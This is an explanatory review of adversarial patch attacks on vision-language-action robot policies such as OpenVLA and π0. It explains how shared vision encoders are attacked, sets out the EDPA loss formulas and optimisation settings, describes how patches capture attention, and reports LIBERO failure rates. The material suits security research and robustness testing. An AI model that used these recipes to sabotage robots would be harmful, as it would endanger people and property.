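# Attacking robot policies through their vision encoders

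## What is a robot policy's vision encoder, and why do so many policies share one?

A robot policy is the program that determines what a robot does next. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take a camera picture and a written instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" and output a short list of numbers that moves an arm and its gripper. The vision encoder is the neural network within the policy that turns the picture into a list of vectors. Few developers train this network from scratch. Most take a public vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images in text, and retrain it to control a robot. The VLM already includes a vision encoder, so policies from different laboratories often use closely related encoders.

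Security researchers care about shared encoders because image networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial patches. An attacker uses optimisation to design these small patterns, which badly distort a network's output whenever they are in view. If many robots have the same encoder, one patch, printed as a sticker, might disable many of them. Whether it does depends on how the encoder connects to the rest of the policy and how much the encoder changes between its initial training and its use in a robot.

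### From picture to movement

OpenVLA is a convenient example. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released its weights and code in 2024, and *OpenVLA* (2024) describes its design.

The software first resizes the camera frame to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. (The developers also tried 384 by 384 pixels, but training took three times as long and the robot did no better.) The vision encoder then produces one vector for each square, called a visual token or embedding. The encoder is a transformer, a type of network whose layers let the vector for each square draw on the vectors for all the others. An object that covers a few squares can therefore alter the tokens of squares it never touches.

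The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each visual token into the input space of a language model, so that the token has the same format as a word. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, processes the 256 visual tokens together with the words of the instruction.

OpenVLA outputs robot movements as text tokens. It describes a movement with seven numbers per time step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and reassigns the 256 rarest tokens in the language model's vocabulary to stand for those bins. The model outputs seven tokens, the software converts them back into numbers, and the arm moves. On a consumer graphics card, this happens about six times a second.

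The last step, the action head, varies more than any other part of these models. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept OpenVLA's encoder and language model but replaced the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous numbers, an approach called direct regression. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts several time steps in a single pass instead of one token after another. Physical Intelligence's policy π0 instead uses flow matching, in which a separate set of weights starts from random noise and corrects it over ten steps into a sequence of 50 future actions (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

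Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compress the whole pipeline into one line:

A = f(E_v(v), E_t(t))

Here v is the camera image and t is the written instruction. E_v is the vision encoder, which here includes the projector, so E_v(v) is a list of N visual tokens, each a vector of d numbers. For OpenVLA with one camera, N is 256. E_t converts the instruction into M vectors of the same length d, one for each piece of text. The function f is the language model and action head together, and A is the resulting action, such as the seven numbers above. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate functions for the encoder, projector, language model and action head.

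The image v appears in the formula only inside E_v, so no later stage has access to the original pixels. If the visual tokens are wrong, f's only other sources of information are the instruction and, in some policies, the robot's own joint angles. This is the reasoning behind attacks on the encoder, but it does not prove that they work, since f might tolerate a good deal of damage to its input.

### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

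Three public encoders come up again and again in this literature.

OpenAI trained CLIP, which it released in 2021, on pictures from the web and their captions. It trained an image network and a text network together so that the vector for a picture ends up close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions in the same batch. The resulting image network is good at identifying what a picture is about, including kinds of objects that have no labelled dataset, but it represents where things are less accurately.

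SigLIP, from Google in 2023, trains on the same kind of data as CLIP but uses a different scoring rule. CLIP's training ranks one caption against all the others in the batch, while SigLIP's training scores each picture-caption pair separately on whether the two belong together. SigLIP's strengths and weakness resemble CLIP's. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) note in *PaliGemma* that models of this type typically lack spatial and relational understanding.

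DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is trained on images without captions. One copy of the network, the student, has to reproduce the output of another copy, the teacher, which receives a different crop of the same photograph. The student also has to fill in hidden squares of the image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's earlier weights. Because it trains on images alone, the network learns the layout of a scene, meaning its edges, parts and surfaces and where they are.

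*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair et al., 2024) compared CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary image classifier as the encoder in a vision-language model, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. CLIP and SigLIP clearly beat the other two across twelve benchmarks. One possible explanation is that CLIP and SigLIP were trained on captions. Another, which the paper suggests, is that their training images included sketches and diagrams from the internet, while DINOv2's did not.

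They then joined the DINOv2 and SigLIP vectors for each square. This makes each token longer but keeps the number of tokens at 256, so it adds almost no computation for the language model. The combination brought significant gains across the benchmarks, with improvements of 5 to 10% on locating objects and on the harder reasoning sets. Combining DINOv2 with CLIP gave no significant gain and did worse at reading text in images.

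The joined encoder appeals to roboticists because a robot that recognises a carrot still has to close its gripper in the right place. The OpenVLA paper compared several vision-language models as starting points, and Prismatic, which has the joined encoder, beat the CLIP-based LLaVA by roughly 10 percentage points of task success. The paper credits the joined encoder, but the comparison can't settle that because Prismatic and LLaVA also differ in other ways. In later experiments, a slightly smaller OpenVLA with SigLIP alone still performed strongly, so joining the two encoders looks sensible but not necessary.

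### Two families of policies

Robot policies borrow vision encoders mostly because robot data is scarce. The largest robot datasets hold between 100,000 and a million examples, according to *OpenVLA*, while the first training stage of PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, used a billion. An encoder trained on web images can recognise objects that no robot in the dataset ever picked up. Borrowing an encoder also saves computation. Training OpenVLA took 64 high-end graphics processors two weeks, even with all the image and language training already done.

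Convenience is another reason policies share an encoder. Black and colleagues say they chose PaliGemma for π0 because it was convenient and fairly small, and that any pretrained vision-language model would fit their framework. Once a policy is public, others build on it. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA as the backbone of numerous later works.

Most of the policies that patch researchers attack descend from either Prismatic-7B, which came out of Karamcheti and colleagues' comparison, or PaliGemma.

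| Policy | Ancestor | Encoder | Did robot training change the encoder? | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | SigLIP + DINOv2 | Yes, along with all other weights | Discrete tokens, 256 bins per number |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Prismatic-7B, by way of OpenVLA | SigLIP + DINOv2 | Yes, in OpenVLA and again through LoRA | Direct regression |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | SigLIP + DINOv2 | Yes, end to end, often through LoRA | Latent action tokens, then a small decoder |
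| CronusVLA (7B) | Prismatic-7B | SigLIP + DINOv2 | Yes, but only through the current frame | Diffusion decoder |
| π0 | PaliGemma | SigLIP | Probably: PaliGemma trained further on robot data | Flow matching |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | SigLIP | Probably: PaliGemma trained further on robot data | Discrete tokens in early training, then flow matching |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to retrain a large model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small correction matrices to add to them. OpenVLA's recipe applies these corrections to every linear layer of the model, including those in the vision encoder, though they amount to only 1.4% of the parameters.

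Unusually, *UniVLA* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has its policy predict four "latent action" tokens, which a decoder of 10.8 million parameters turns into commands for a particular robot. The vocabulary for these tokens comes from a network trained to compress the change between two video frames about a second apart, measured in DINOv2's features instead of pixels. UniVLA therefore uses DINOv2 both as part of its vision encoder and to define its latent actions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a study of how robust VLAs are, reports that the last stage of training, which adapts the policy to a specific robot, tunes the entire model end to end.

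*CronusVLA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses several past frames, whereas OpenVLA uses a single frame. It starts from a single-frame policy of the OpenVLA type and keeps that policy's pair of encoders. Training blocks the signal from past frames, so only the current frame updates the encoders and language model. The decoder that combines the frames uses diffusion, a close relative of flow matching.

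The entries for π0 and π0.5 are less certain. For π0, Black and colleagues describe training PaliGemma further as one block, which suggests that the weights of its SigLIP part changed along with the rest. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 280,000 training steps with discrete action tokens and another 80,000 after adding the flow-matching head. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that this training updated a large fraction of PaliGemma's 3 billion parameters.

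Vision-language models usually keep their vision encoder frozen, but no encoder in the table is known to have stayed frozen. Karamcheti and colleagues found that updating the encoder made their models significantly worse, especially at locating objects, so they kept it frozen. OpenVLA reports that, contrary to initial expectations, updating the encoder was crucial. It suggests as a possible reason that web training leaves out the fine spatial detail that precise movement needs. A robot's encoder is therefore a modified version of a public network, and how much it has changed is an open question for any attack that relies on the public version.

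As described, the two families appear to start from nearly the same SigLIP. Beyer and colleagues started PaliGemma from a public "shape-optimised" SigLIP with about 400 million parameters, and its first training stage used 224-pixel images. Karamcheti and colleagues also used the shape-optimised SigLIP at 224 pixels for Prismatic. The model type and image size match, but this doesn't establish that the weight files were identical. Prismatic's SigLIP then stayed fixed until robot training began, whereas PaliGemma's was updated during the first stage, which used a billion examples. As a result, π0's encoder already differed from OpenVLA's before π0 was trained on any robot data.

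PaliGemma also differs in the image resolutions it accepts. Its successor, described in *PaliGemma 2* (2024), comes in versions for images of 224, 448 and 896 pixels a side, which become 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens respectively. PaliGemma has no DINOv2 component, and its projector is a single linear layer.

A growing number of policies fall outside these families. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which presents an open robot arm and a policy, lists Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and SmolVLM alongside PaliGemma and Prismatic as common starting points. Its own policy, OpenEAI-VLA, uses the newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a flow-matching head. A policy built on a Qwen model uses that model's vision encoder. Policies share an encoder because they start from the same vision-language model, so when developers switch models, the set of robots with a common encoder changes too.

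### The patch, and what the attacker has

An adversarial patch replaces part of the picture. Xu and colleagues write the patched image as

v' = (1 − p) ⊙ v + p ⊙ δ

where v is the clean image, δ is the patch, and p is a mask with the value 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where p is 0 the original picture survives, and where p is 1 the patch takes its place. Older attacks on image networks add faint noise to every pixel, which requires control of the camera's data stream. A patch is plainly visible, but anyone can print one and stick it on a table.

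The patch is usually 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 5% of the area. Unrotated, it touches 16 to 25 of the image's 256 14-pixel squares, depending on its position. Pang and colleagues place it at random positions during both optimisation and testing. During optimisation they also rotate and shear it and vary its brightness and contrast, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact view. They optimise universal patches, meaning a single pattern has to work across scenes and instructions.

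How the attacker designs δ depends on which weights are available. With white-box access, the attacker has the entire victim policy and can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the robot's movement. The first patch attacks on VLAs, by Taowen Wang and colleagues, needed white-box access. With encoder-only access, the attacker has the victim's encoder but not its language model or action head, and aims to distort the visual tokens. Xu and colleagues designed their attack for this case. With black-box access, the attacker has none of the victim's weights, but can optimise the patch on a different policy, called a surrogate, and rely on the effect carrying over to the victim, as Lu and colleagues do. Pang and colleagues allow their attacker even less, only the public vision-language model from which the victim was built and a public set of images and instructions. They acknowledge that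 the attacker must still know which vision-language model that was.

Robot training changes the encoder, so the public SigLIP is not the victim's encoder, and an attacker who has the victim's version will often have the rest of the policy too. The term "encoder-only access" therefore describes what the attack's calculation uses more than what a likely attacker has. An attacker with only the public SigLIP should be classed as having black-box access.

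### Where the tests take place

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulator in which a virtual Franka Emika Panda arm carries out tabletop tasks. It has four suites, each with ten tasks and 500 expert demonstrations for training. The Spatial suite varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should achieve, and Long consists of tasks with many steps. OpenVLA has a separately tuned model for each suite, while UniVLA and π0.5 each have one model for all four.

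BridgeData V2 is a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots at work. Attackers use its realistic images to optimise patches, even when they test those patches in LIBERO. Researchers can run a policy on a patched frame and measure how much the predicted movement changes, but because the recording is fixed, they cannot find out whether the robot would have failed the task.

Papers report results in three ways. The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that the robot completes, and the failure rate is the share it doesn't. The relative attack success rate is the share of tasks the robot fails with a patch, among those it completes without one. The same experiment can look mild or severe depending on the measure, so each figure below is labeled with the one it uses.

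Pang and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA show the difference. The policy's average success rate over the four suites was 68.75% without a patch and 48.98% with a patch of unoptimised random noise. The failure rate therefore rose from about 31% to 51%. The relative attack success rate was about 29%, assuming that no task failed without the patch but succeeded with it. Kim and colleagues report a higher unpatched success rate of 76.5% for OpenVLA on the same four suites, so it is safest to compare success rates with the unpatched result in the same paper.

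The standard control is a patch of random noise, called the random-patch control, because any patch hides part of the scene. Here it lowered OpenVLA's success rate by nearly 20 percentage points, and a blank grey square of the same size lowered it slightly more. An optimised patch has to lower success by more than these patches do before any of the drop can be attributed to the optimisation.

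## How can an attack make a robot fail without using its action head?

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; ICCV 2025) introduced the first patch attacks on VLAs, which targeted OpenVLA and used its action head. The method runs a patched camera image through the whole policy, compares the predicted movement with the correct one from a recorded demonstration, and calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to make the prediction worse. Later attacks left the language model, the action head and the correct movements out of this calculation. Attackers using these methods don't need any of the three, but they can't control what the robot does when it fails.

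### Attacks on the predicted movement

Neighbouring bins in OpenVLA's output differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that makes the model pick a wrong bin could leave the arm on almost the same path. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote objectives that account for the size and direction of the movement.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes an output number as far as possible from its correct value. If the allowed range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, the target is −1, the farther end. The model gives each bin of the range a probability, so UADA averages the bin values, weighted by those probabilities, and changes the patch to move this average towards the target.

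The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) deals only with the three position numbers. It turns the predicted direction of the gripper away from the correct one and increases the distance between the two predictions.

The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) makes the model output a value the attacker chose. In the main tests that value was zero, which stops the arm from moving along one axis or turning about it.

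If the goal was only to make the robot fail, the refinements hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues also tried a plain attack that only pushes the model off the correct bin. When this attack and UADA each targeted the first position number, both raised OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO from 23.5% to 99.8%. UADA moved that number further, by 21% of the largest possible error compared with 14% for the plain attack. TMA's success depended on which number it fixed at zero. Fixing any one of the position numbers made the robot fail more than 99% of the time, but fixing the rotation about the x-axis made it fail 67.6% of the time, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

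All three objectives require gradients through a language model with 7 billion parameters. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one UADA patch takes about 15 hours to compute on a single high-end graphics processor. The objectives also depend on the output format. UADA needs bins whose order matches the size of the movement, and UPA requires knowing which outputs are positions. A flow-matching policy such as π0 has no bin probabilities for UADA to average. An attacker could write a similar objective for continuous outputs, but would need a new one for each kind of action head, and all of the victim's weights each time.

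### The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which Xu and colleagues published in October 2025, stops the calculation at the projector. It tries to make the visual tokens as different as possible from what they would be without the patch. The attacker has to run the policy to find out whether the robot then fails.

The attacker needs the victim's vision encoder and projector, plus a set of camera images with their instructions. Xu and colleagues list the encoder's parameters as the only access required, but one of their two losses also uses the instruction's word vectors. In a model like OpenVLA, these come from a lookup table at the language model's input, so the attacker also needs that table, though none of the language model's layers. The attack uses no correct actions and no information about the robot arm.

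In each round of the optimisation, the program draws 16 images with their instructions and pastes the current patch into each image. It runs the clean and patched versions through the encoder and projector, which turn each clean image into tokens p₁ to p_N and its patched version into tokens p′₁ to p′_N. It then calculates two losses from these tokens and changes the patch's pixels to increase them. The step size is 2/255, or two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Xu and colleagues run up to 50,000 rounds.

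Xu and colleagues call the first loss the patch contrastive loss:

L_patch = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from less similar vectors. The formula is a version of InfoNCE, which belongs to the same family as CLIP's caption-ranking rule. The loss measures how hard it is to match each clean token to its own patched version among all the patched tokens. Developers normally use InfoNCE to train encoders, lowering it so that matching pairs end up close together, but the attacker raises it to make the clean and patched versions of each token harder to match.

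The other loss, the image-instruction alignment loss, brings in the M word vectors w₁ to w_M:

L_align = (1/(N·M)) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

The attack measures how much the patch changes the similarity between each visual token and each word. Increases and decreases count equally, so the patch only has to disturb the existing relations between tokens and words, not make a bowl look like a carrot.

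The attack maximises a weighted sum:

α₁ · L_patch + (1 − α₁) · L_align, with α₁ = 0.8

The two losses can have very different sizes, so the program first normalises each one by a running average to make the 0.8 meaningful.

Xu and colleagues included the contrastive loss because some VLAs relate images to words poorly, which leaves the alignment loss little to disturb. They tested this by varying α₁ from 0 to 1. On OpenVLA, every setting produced an effective patch, even when only one of the losses was used. OpenVLA-OFT failed most often at 0.2, though the differences were small. On π0, the failure rate rose clearly as α₁ increased, so the contrastive loss accounted for most of the attack's effect there.

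Pang and colleagues argue that the alignment loss adds little to EDPA on a public vision-language model. Such a model hasn't trained on robot images, so its image and instruction vectors hardly match to begin with, and EDPA is left with essentially its contrastive loss. Xu and colleagues' results for π0 fit this argument. Their results for OpenVLA don't, but OpenVLA's encoder had trained on robot data, and Pang and colleagues were discussing models that hadn't.

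For policies with a second camera on the wrist, Xu and colleagues optimise a separate patch for each view. The wrist camera moves with the arm, and they had no way to calculate how one physical sticker would look from both cameras at once. Their multi-camera tests therefore correspond to two stickers, each visible to one camera.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose an image has only two tokens, p₁ = (1, 0) and p₂ = (0, 1), and the temperature is 1. For the alignment loss, suppose the instruction is a single word with the vector (1, 0). The last column shows a simpler loss, one minus the cosine similarity between each clean token and its patched version, averaged over the tokens. Several attacks described below use this type of loss.

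| Effect of the patch | Contrastive loss | Alignment loss | One minus cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| The tokens swap places | 1.313 | 1 | 1 |
| Both become (0.707, 0.707) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.293 |
| Both become (−0.707, −0.707) | 0.693 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

If the patch leaves the tokens unchanged, p₁ has similarity 1 to its own patched version and 0 to the other token, so the contrastive loss is −log(e / (e + 1)), or 0.313. The loss isn't zero because at this temperature the wrong match still gets some weight. If the patch swaps the two tokens, these similarities become 0 and 1, and the loss rises to −log(1 / (1 + e)), or 1.313.

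In the third row, both patched tokens have collapsed to the same diagonal vector. Each clean token is equally similar to both of them, so matching is no better than chance and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. That is about half the loss for a swap, but the damage is arguably worse. The language model receives the same vector twice and cannot recover what was in either square, whereas a swap keeps all the information but puts it in the wrong places.

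The last row shows a related problem. The tokens have again collapsed, but onto a vector that points the opposite way, much farther from where they started. The contrastive loss is still 0.693 because it compares the patched tokens with each other and has no term for how far they have moved as a group. Once all the tokens are equal, shifting them together does not improve the loss. Pang and colleagues' own attack adds an absolute term for this reason. EDPA's alignment loss partly fixes the problem, since its value differs between the last two rows.

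The example is limited because a real image has 256 tokens. If these were all perpendicular to each other, the contrastive loss at temperature 1 would be 4.55 with no change and about 5.55 for either a complete reshuffle or a total collapse. At temperature 0.1, it would be about 0.01 with no change, 10.01 for the reshuffle and 5.55 for the collapse. The temperature therefore affects how strongly the loss favours reshuffling over collapse. At either temperature, a collapse gives the same loss wherever the tokens end up.

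### How a small patch changes distant tokens

Both EDPA losses average over all 256 tokens, but an unrotated patch touches at most 25 of the squares. If the patch affected only the tokens of those squares, fewer than a tenth of the terms in each average would change much. The optimiser can do far better by finding a pattern that also alters the tokens of squares the patch doesn't cover. Pang and colleagues designed their own loss over the full grid to get this effect.

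A patch can affect those other squares through self-attention. In each layer of a transformer, every token has three vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer multiplies its query with the keys of all the tokens, which gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer mixes the values according to these weights. A patch can therefore interfere by changing the values that its own squares contribute, or by raising its scores so that those values get more weight when other tokens are updated.

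Raising a patch token's score can greatly increase its weight. If all 256 tokens have the same score, each has a weight of 0.4%. Raising one patch token's score by 8 increases its weight to 92%, which leaves 8% for the other 255 tokens combined.

Researchers found this weakness in image classifiers before anyone attacked a VLA. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared vision transformers with identically trained convolutional networks. When they degraded 32 of an image's 196 squares with ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, the transformer misclassified 1.8% of images and the convolutional network 3.7%. When they adversarially optimised a single square, the error rates were 61.5% for the transformer and 30.6% for the convolutional network. Their attention maps suggest this happened because the transformer gave little weight to squares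 with ordinary damage but a lot to the adversarial square. This difference in attention may also help explain why an optimised patch does more harm to a robot than a random one of the same size.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Give Me Your Attention* when a single token can capture the attention of the others. It is easier when the tokens have many dimensions, their average is far from zero, and the matrices that produce queries and keys stretch some directions strongly. Training seems to create this strong stretching. In the first layer of one vision transformer, the largest stretch was about 61 after training, compared with 0.8 for random starting weights. When the attack used losses that act directly on the attention scores, a patch covering 0.5% of the image could reduce a classifier's accuracy to 0%.

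Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attack that only follows the gradient from the final output therefore tends to ignore the attention weights, so they wrote losses for the attention scores. EDPA has no such loss, so its patch may spread through the encoder mostly by passing on bad values rather than by capturing attention.

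Xu and colleagues examined attention at a later stage, in the first and last layers of OpenVLA's language model. They placed a patch in the top left corner of the image and mapped how much weight the words of the instruction gave to each image square. Without a patch, the words gave weight to the robot arm and the important objects. A patch of random noise changed this only slightly. With an EDPA patch, the words in both layers gave most of their weight to the corner with the patch, and the objects and the arm lost most of theirs.

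These maps show that the patch's tokens leave the projector in a form that draws the words' attention, since the shift already appears in the first layer of the language model. A patch can thus do harm even if the tokens for the carrot and the bowl are fairly intact, because the words hardly attend to them any more. The maps don't show how much the tokens of uncovered squares changed inside the vision encoder. They also cover only a few sample words, and a change in attention can accompany a failure without causing it.

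Pang and colleagues took a more direct measurement, using their own patch to compare OpenVLA's visual tokens for clean and patched images at successive stages. The similarity rose between the projector and the first layer of the language model, which they attribute to the mostly clean tokens diluting the damage. It then fell through the deeper layers as the damage spread. This suggests that much of the spreading happens after the vision encoder, in layers that the attacker's loss on the visual tokens does not include.

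Other attacks explicitly target attention. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) optimised a printable patch so that, when a policy produces an action, its attention to the image concentrates on the patch. They attribute the robot's failures to the policy attending less to the parts of the scene that matter for the task.

### Earlier attacks on vision-language models

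The idea of attacking only the encoder came from work on models that answer questions about images. Xu and colleagues cite five studies from 2022 to 2025 that attacked the internal vectors of such models, and reason that robot policies built on them would probably have the same weakness. The earlier attacks mostly added faint noise to the whole image, while EDPA uses a patch.

Many early encoder attacks targeted CLIP's class token, which summarises the whole picture and is useful for classification. One version of AttackVLM, from 2023, altered an image so that its class token moved towards that of a different picture the attacker had chosen. However, models such as LLaVA discard the class token and use CLIP's vectors for the individual squares of the image.

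*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, corrected this. The attack minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered vectors for the squares. It uses only the vision encoder, without text, labels or a language model. It changes each pixel by at most 2 or 4 of the 255 brightness levels and recalculates the noise for every image in 100 steps.

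They supported the design with two mathematical results. One gives a lower limit on how much of the attack's effect gets through the projector. If the attack changes the encoder's output by at least Δ, and the projector is a single matrix whose smallest singular value is σ, the language model's input changes by at least σ · Δ. σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale any change, so the projector cannot cancel the attack as long as σ is above zero. The guarantee covers a linear projector like PaliGemma's but not OpenVLA's two-layer projector. It also applies only to the language model's input, so it does not establish that the model's answers will change.

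Mei and colleagues also calculated that an attack on the class token disturbs the square tokens at most about 3/√n times as much as a direct attack of the same strength, where n is the number of squares. For 256 squares, this is less than a fifth. Their experimental results were consistent with this limit. They scored captions by similarity to captions that people had written, and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 115.5 on clean images. With noise of up to 4 levels, attacking the class token lowered the score to 25.5, attacking both kinds of token lowered it to 10.5, and attacking only the square tokens lowered it to 7.1.

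The choice of loss also mattered. In the same test, maximising the Euclidean distance between the vectors lowered the score only to 39.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that this distance can grow through large changes in a few dimensions that the projector is insensitive to, whereas lowering cosine similarity changes the direction of the whole vector.

Across three vision-language models, the attack reduced the average caption score by 94.5%, from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, from 33.3% to 8.1%. On the more general VQAv2 questions, it fell by 45.2%, from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues attribute the smaller losses on questions to the models' attention, which gave more weight to the text and a little less to the image than it did when they wrote captions. A language model can apparently rely on its text input when its visual input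 is bad. A robot would benefit less from this, because an instruction like "put the carrot in the bowl" doesn't contain the carrot's position.

A white-box attack with full access to the model did slightly more damage than VEAttack. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's caption score to 3.1 and its TextVQA accuracy to zero, while VEAttack lowered them to 7.1 and 10.1%. But the white-box attack took about 42 hours on the caption test, compared with 8.5 for VEAttack, or 5.3 for a faster version of VEAttack with stronger noise.

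Zhang and colleagues' ADVLA applies almost the same method to OpenVLA. It lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered tokens after the projector, computing fresh noise for every camera frame. Noise of up to 4 brightness levels, computed in six steps, made the robot fail every LIBERO task, while random noise of the same strength gave a failure rate of about 25%. Zhang and colleagues describe ADVLA as thousands of times faster than UADA, at 0.06 seconds per step against 15 hours per patch. The comparison is uneven because a finished patch works on every frame, while ADVLA needs about 0.36 seconds for each new frame, roughly twice as long as OpenVLA takes to output a movement. ADVLA also requires the attacker to be able to alter the camera's data stream.

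VEAttack also gave early evidence of how these attacks carry over between encoders. Mei and colleagues calculated noise on the original CLIP and used it against LLaVA models with other versions of CLIP, including FARE, which was trained further to resist adversarial noise. The noise reduced the caption score of the LLaVA with the original CLIP to 3.7, but the one with FARE scored 100.4, barely below its 102.4 on clean images. The attack worked fairly well in the other direction. Noise calculated on FARE lowered the score of the ordinary LLaVA from 115.5 to 38.7, and that of MiniGPT-4, which has a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9. Mei and colleagues think that because FARE resists faint, fine-grained noise, the optimiser has to find changes that damage encoders in general.

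Noise made on CLIP did not work on FARE, even though FARE started from CLIP's weights. But FARE's extra training was specifically aimed at resisting such noise, and ordinary robot training doesn't have that aim.

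## How often do robots fail when their own encoder is attacked?

An attack is easiest when the attacker has the victim's own encoder weights, because the patch does not have to work on a different model. Xu and colleagues tested EDPA this way on the released LIBERO-trained versions of OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. For every condition, they ran each of the ten tasks in a suite 50 times with each of three random seeds, for a total of 1,500 attempts per suite. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot did not finish within a fixed number of steps.

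The table gives failure rates in percent. The averages over the four suites are simple means.

| Policy | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 14.1 | 12.0 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA | Random noise | 34.8 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
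| OpenVLA-OFT | Random noise | 8.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 14.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | EDPA | 39.7 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| π0 | None | 3.5 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| π0 | Random noise | 4.0 | 4.3 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 19.4 |
| π0 | EDPA | 29.8 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 46.1 |

With an EDPA patch in view, OpenVLA failed every attempt. The average failure rate rose by 62.0 points for OpenVLA-OFT and by 31.4 points for π0. In relative terms, the patch caused failure in roughly 64% of the tasks that OpenVLA-OFT would otherwise have completed and 37% of those that π0 would have completed. OpenVLA-OFT still completed about six in ten tasks in the Spatial suite but only one in five in the Goal suite, even though a random patch had hardly affected it there.

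In these results, π0 failed 40.8% of attempts on the Long suite even without a patch. Lu and colleagues measured a 21% failure rate without a patch for π0 on the same suite, from 100 attempts. When two groups get such different clean results for a model of the same name, a difference of ten or twenty points between their attack results means little.

Xu and colleagues also varied the patch from 2% to 10% of the image area. Larger patches made all three policies fail more often.

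### Comparison with attacks on the whole policy

Xu and colleagues compared EDPA on OpenVLA with UADA and UPA, which need the whole policy. UADA and UPA each produced an average failure rate of 97.4%, and EDPA produced 100%. These rates are all too close to 100% to rank the attacks, but they show that an attacker loses nothing on this policy by ignoring everything after the projector.

Xu and colleagues did not test UADA and UPA on the other two policies because the two attacks are hard to adapt to models other than OpenVLA. It is therefore unclear whether the 64.8% for OpenVLA-OFT is close to the worst that any patch of this size can do, or whether a stronger attack on the whole policy could do far more.

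UADA's results depend on its settings. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on the OpenVLA model for the Spatial suite. Targeting only the first position number raised the failure rate from 16.0% to 38.8%, far below the 99.8% average that Wang and colleagues reported for the same target. When the attack targeted all three position numbers, the robot failed every time.

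These results all come from a simulator. The closest test on a physical robot is by Wang and colleagues, who attacked OpenVLA's predicted movements rather than its encoder. They used four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Of the cases where the robot succeeded without a patch, it failed 43% with one, which is less than half the failure rate that the same family of attacks achieved in simulation.

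### One recipe or one patch?

Xu and colleagues call EDPA "model-agnostic", which could mean either that one procedure produces working patches for many models or that one finished patch works on many models. The results above support only the first meaning.

For each victim, the attacker optimises a new patch against that victim's encoder and projector. The same two losses work with all three kinds of action head, so a developer could use this method to test a new policy without first working out how to attack its action head.

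But the main tests don't include a patch optimised on one of the three policies and used against another. The three policies have nine sets of weights in total, because OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT each have separate weights for each of the four LIBERO suites, while π0 has one set for all four. Xu and colleagues come closest to testing one patch on several models in an appendix, where they optimised patches on each victim's base model. Those patches were weaker.

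The result is more alarming if the same sticker works on different models, because someone could then stop a warehouse of different robots using one model's encoder weights and copies of one sticker. If only the recipe for making stickers is general, they would need the encoder weights of each model and a separate sticker for each.

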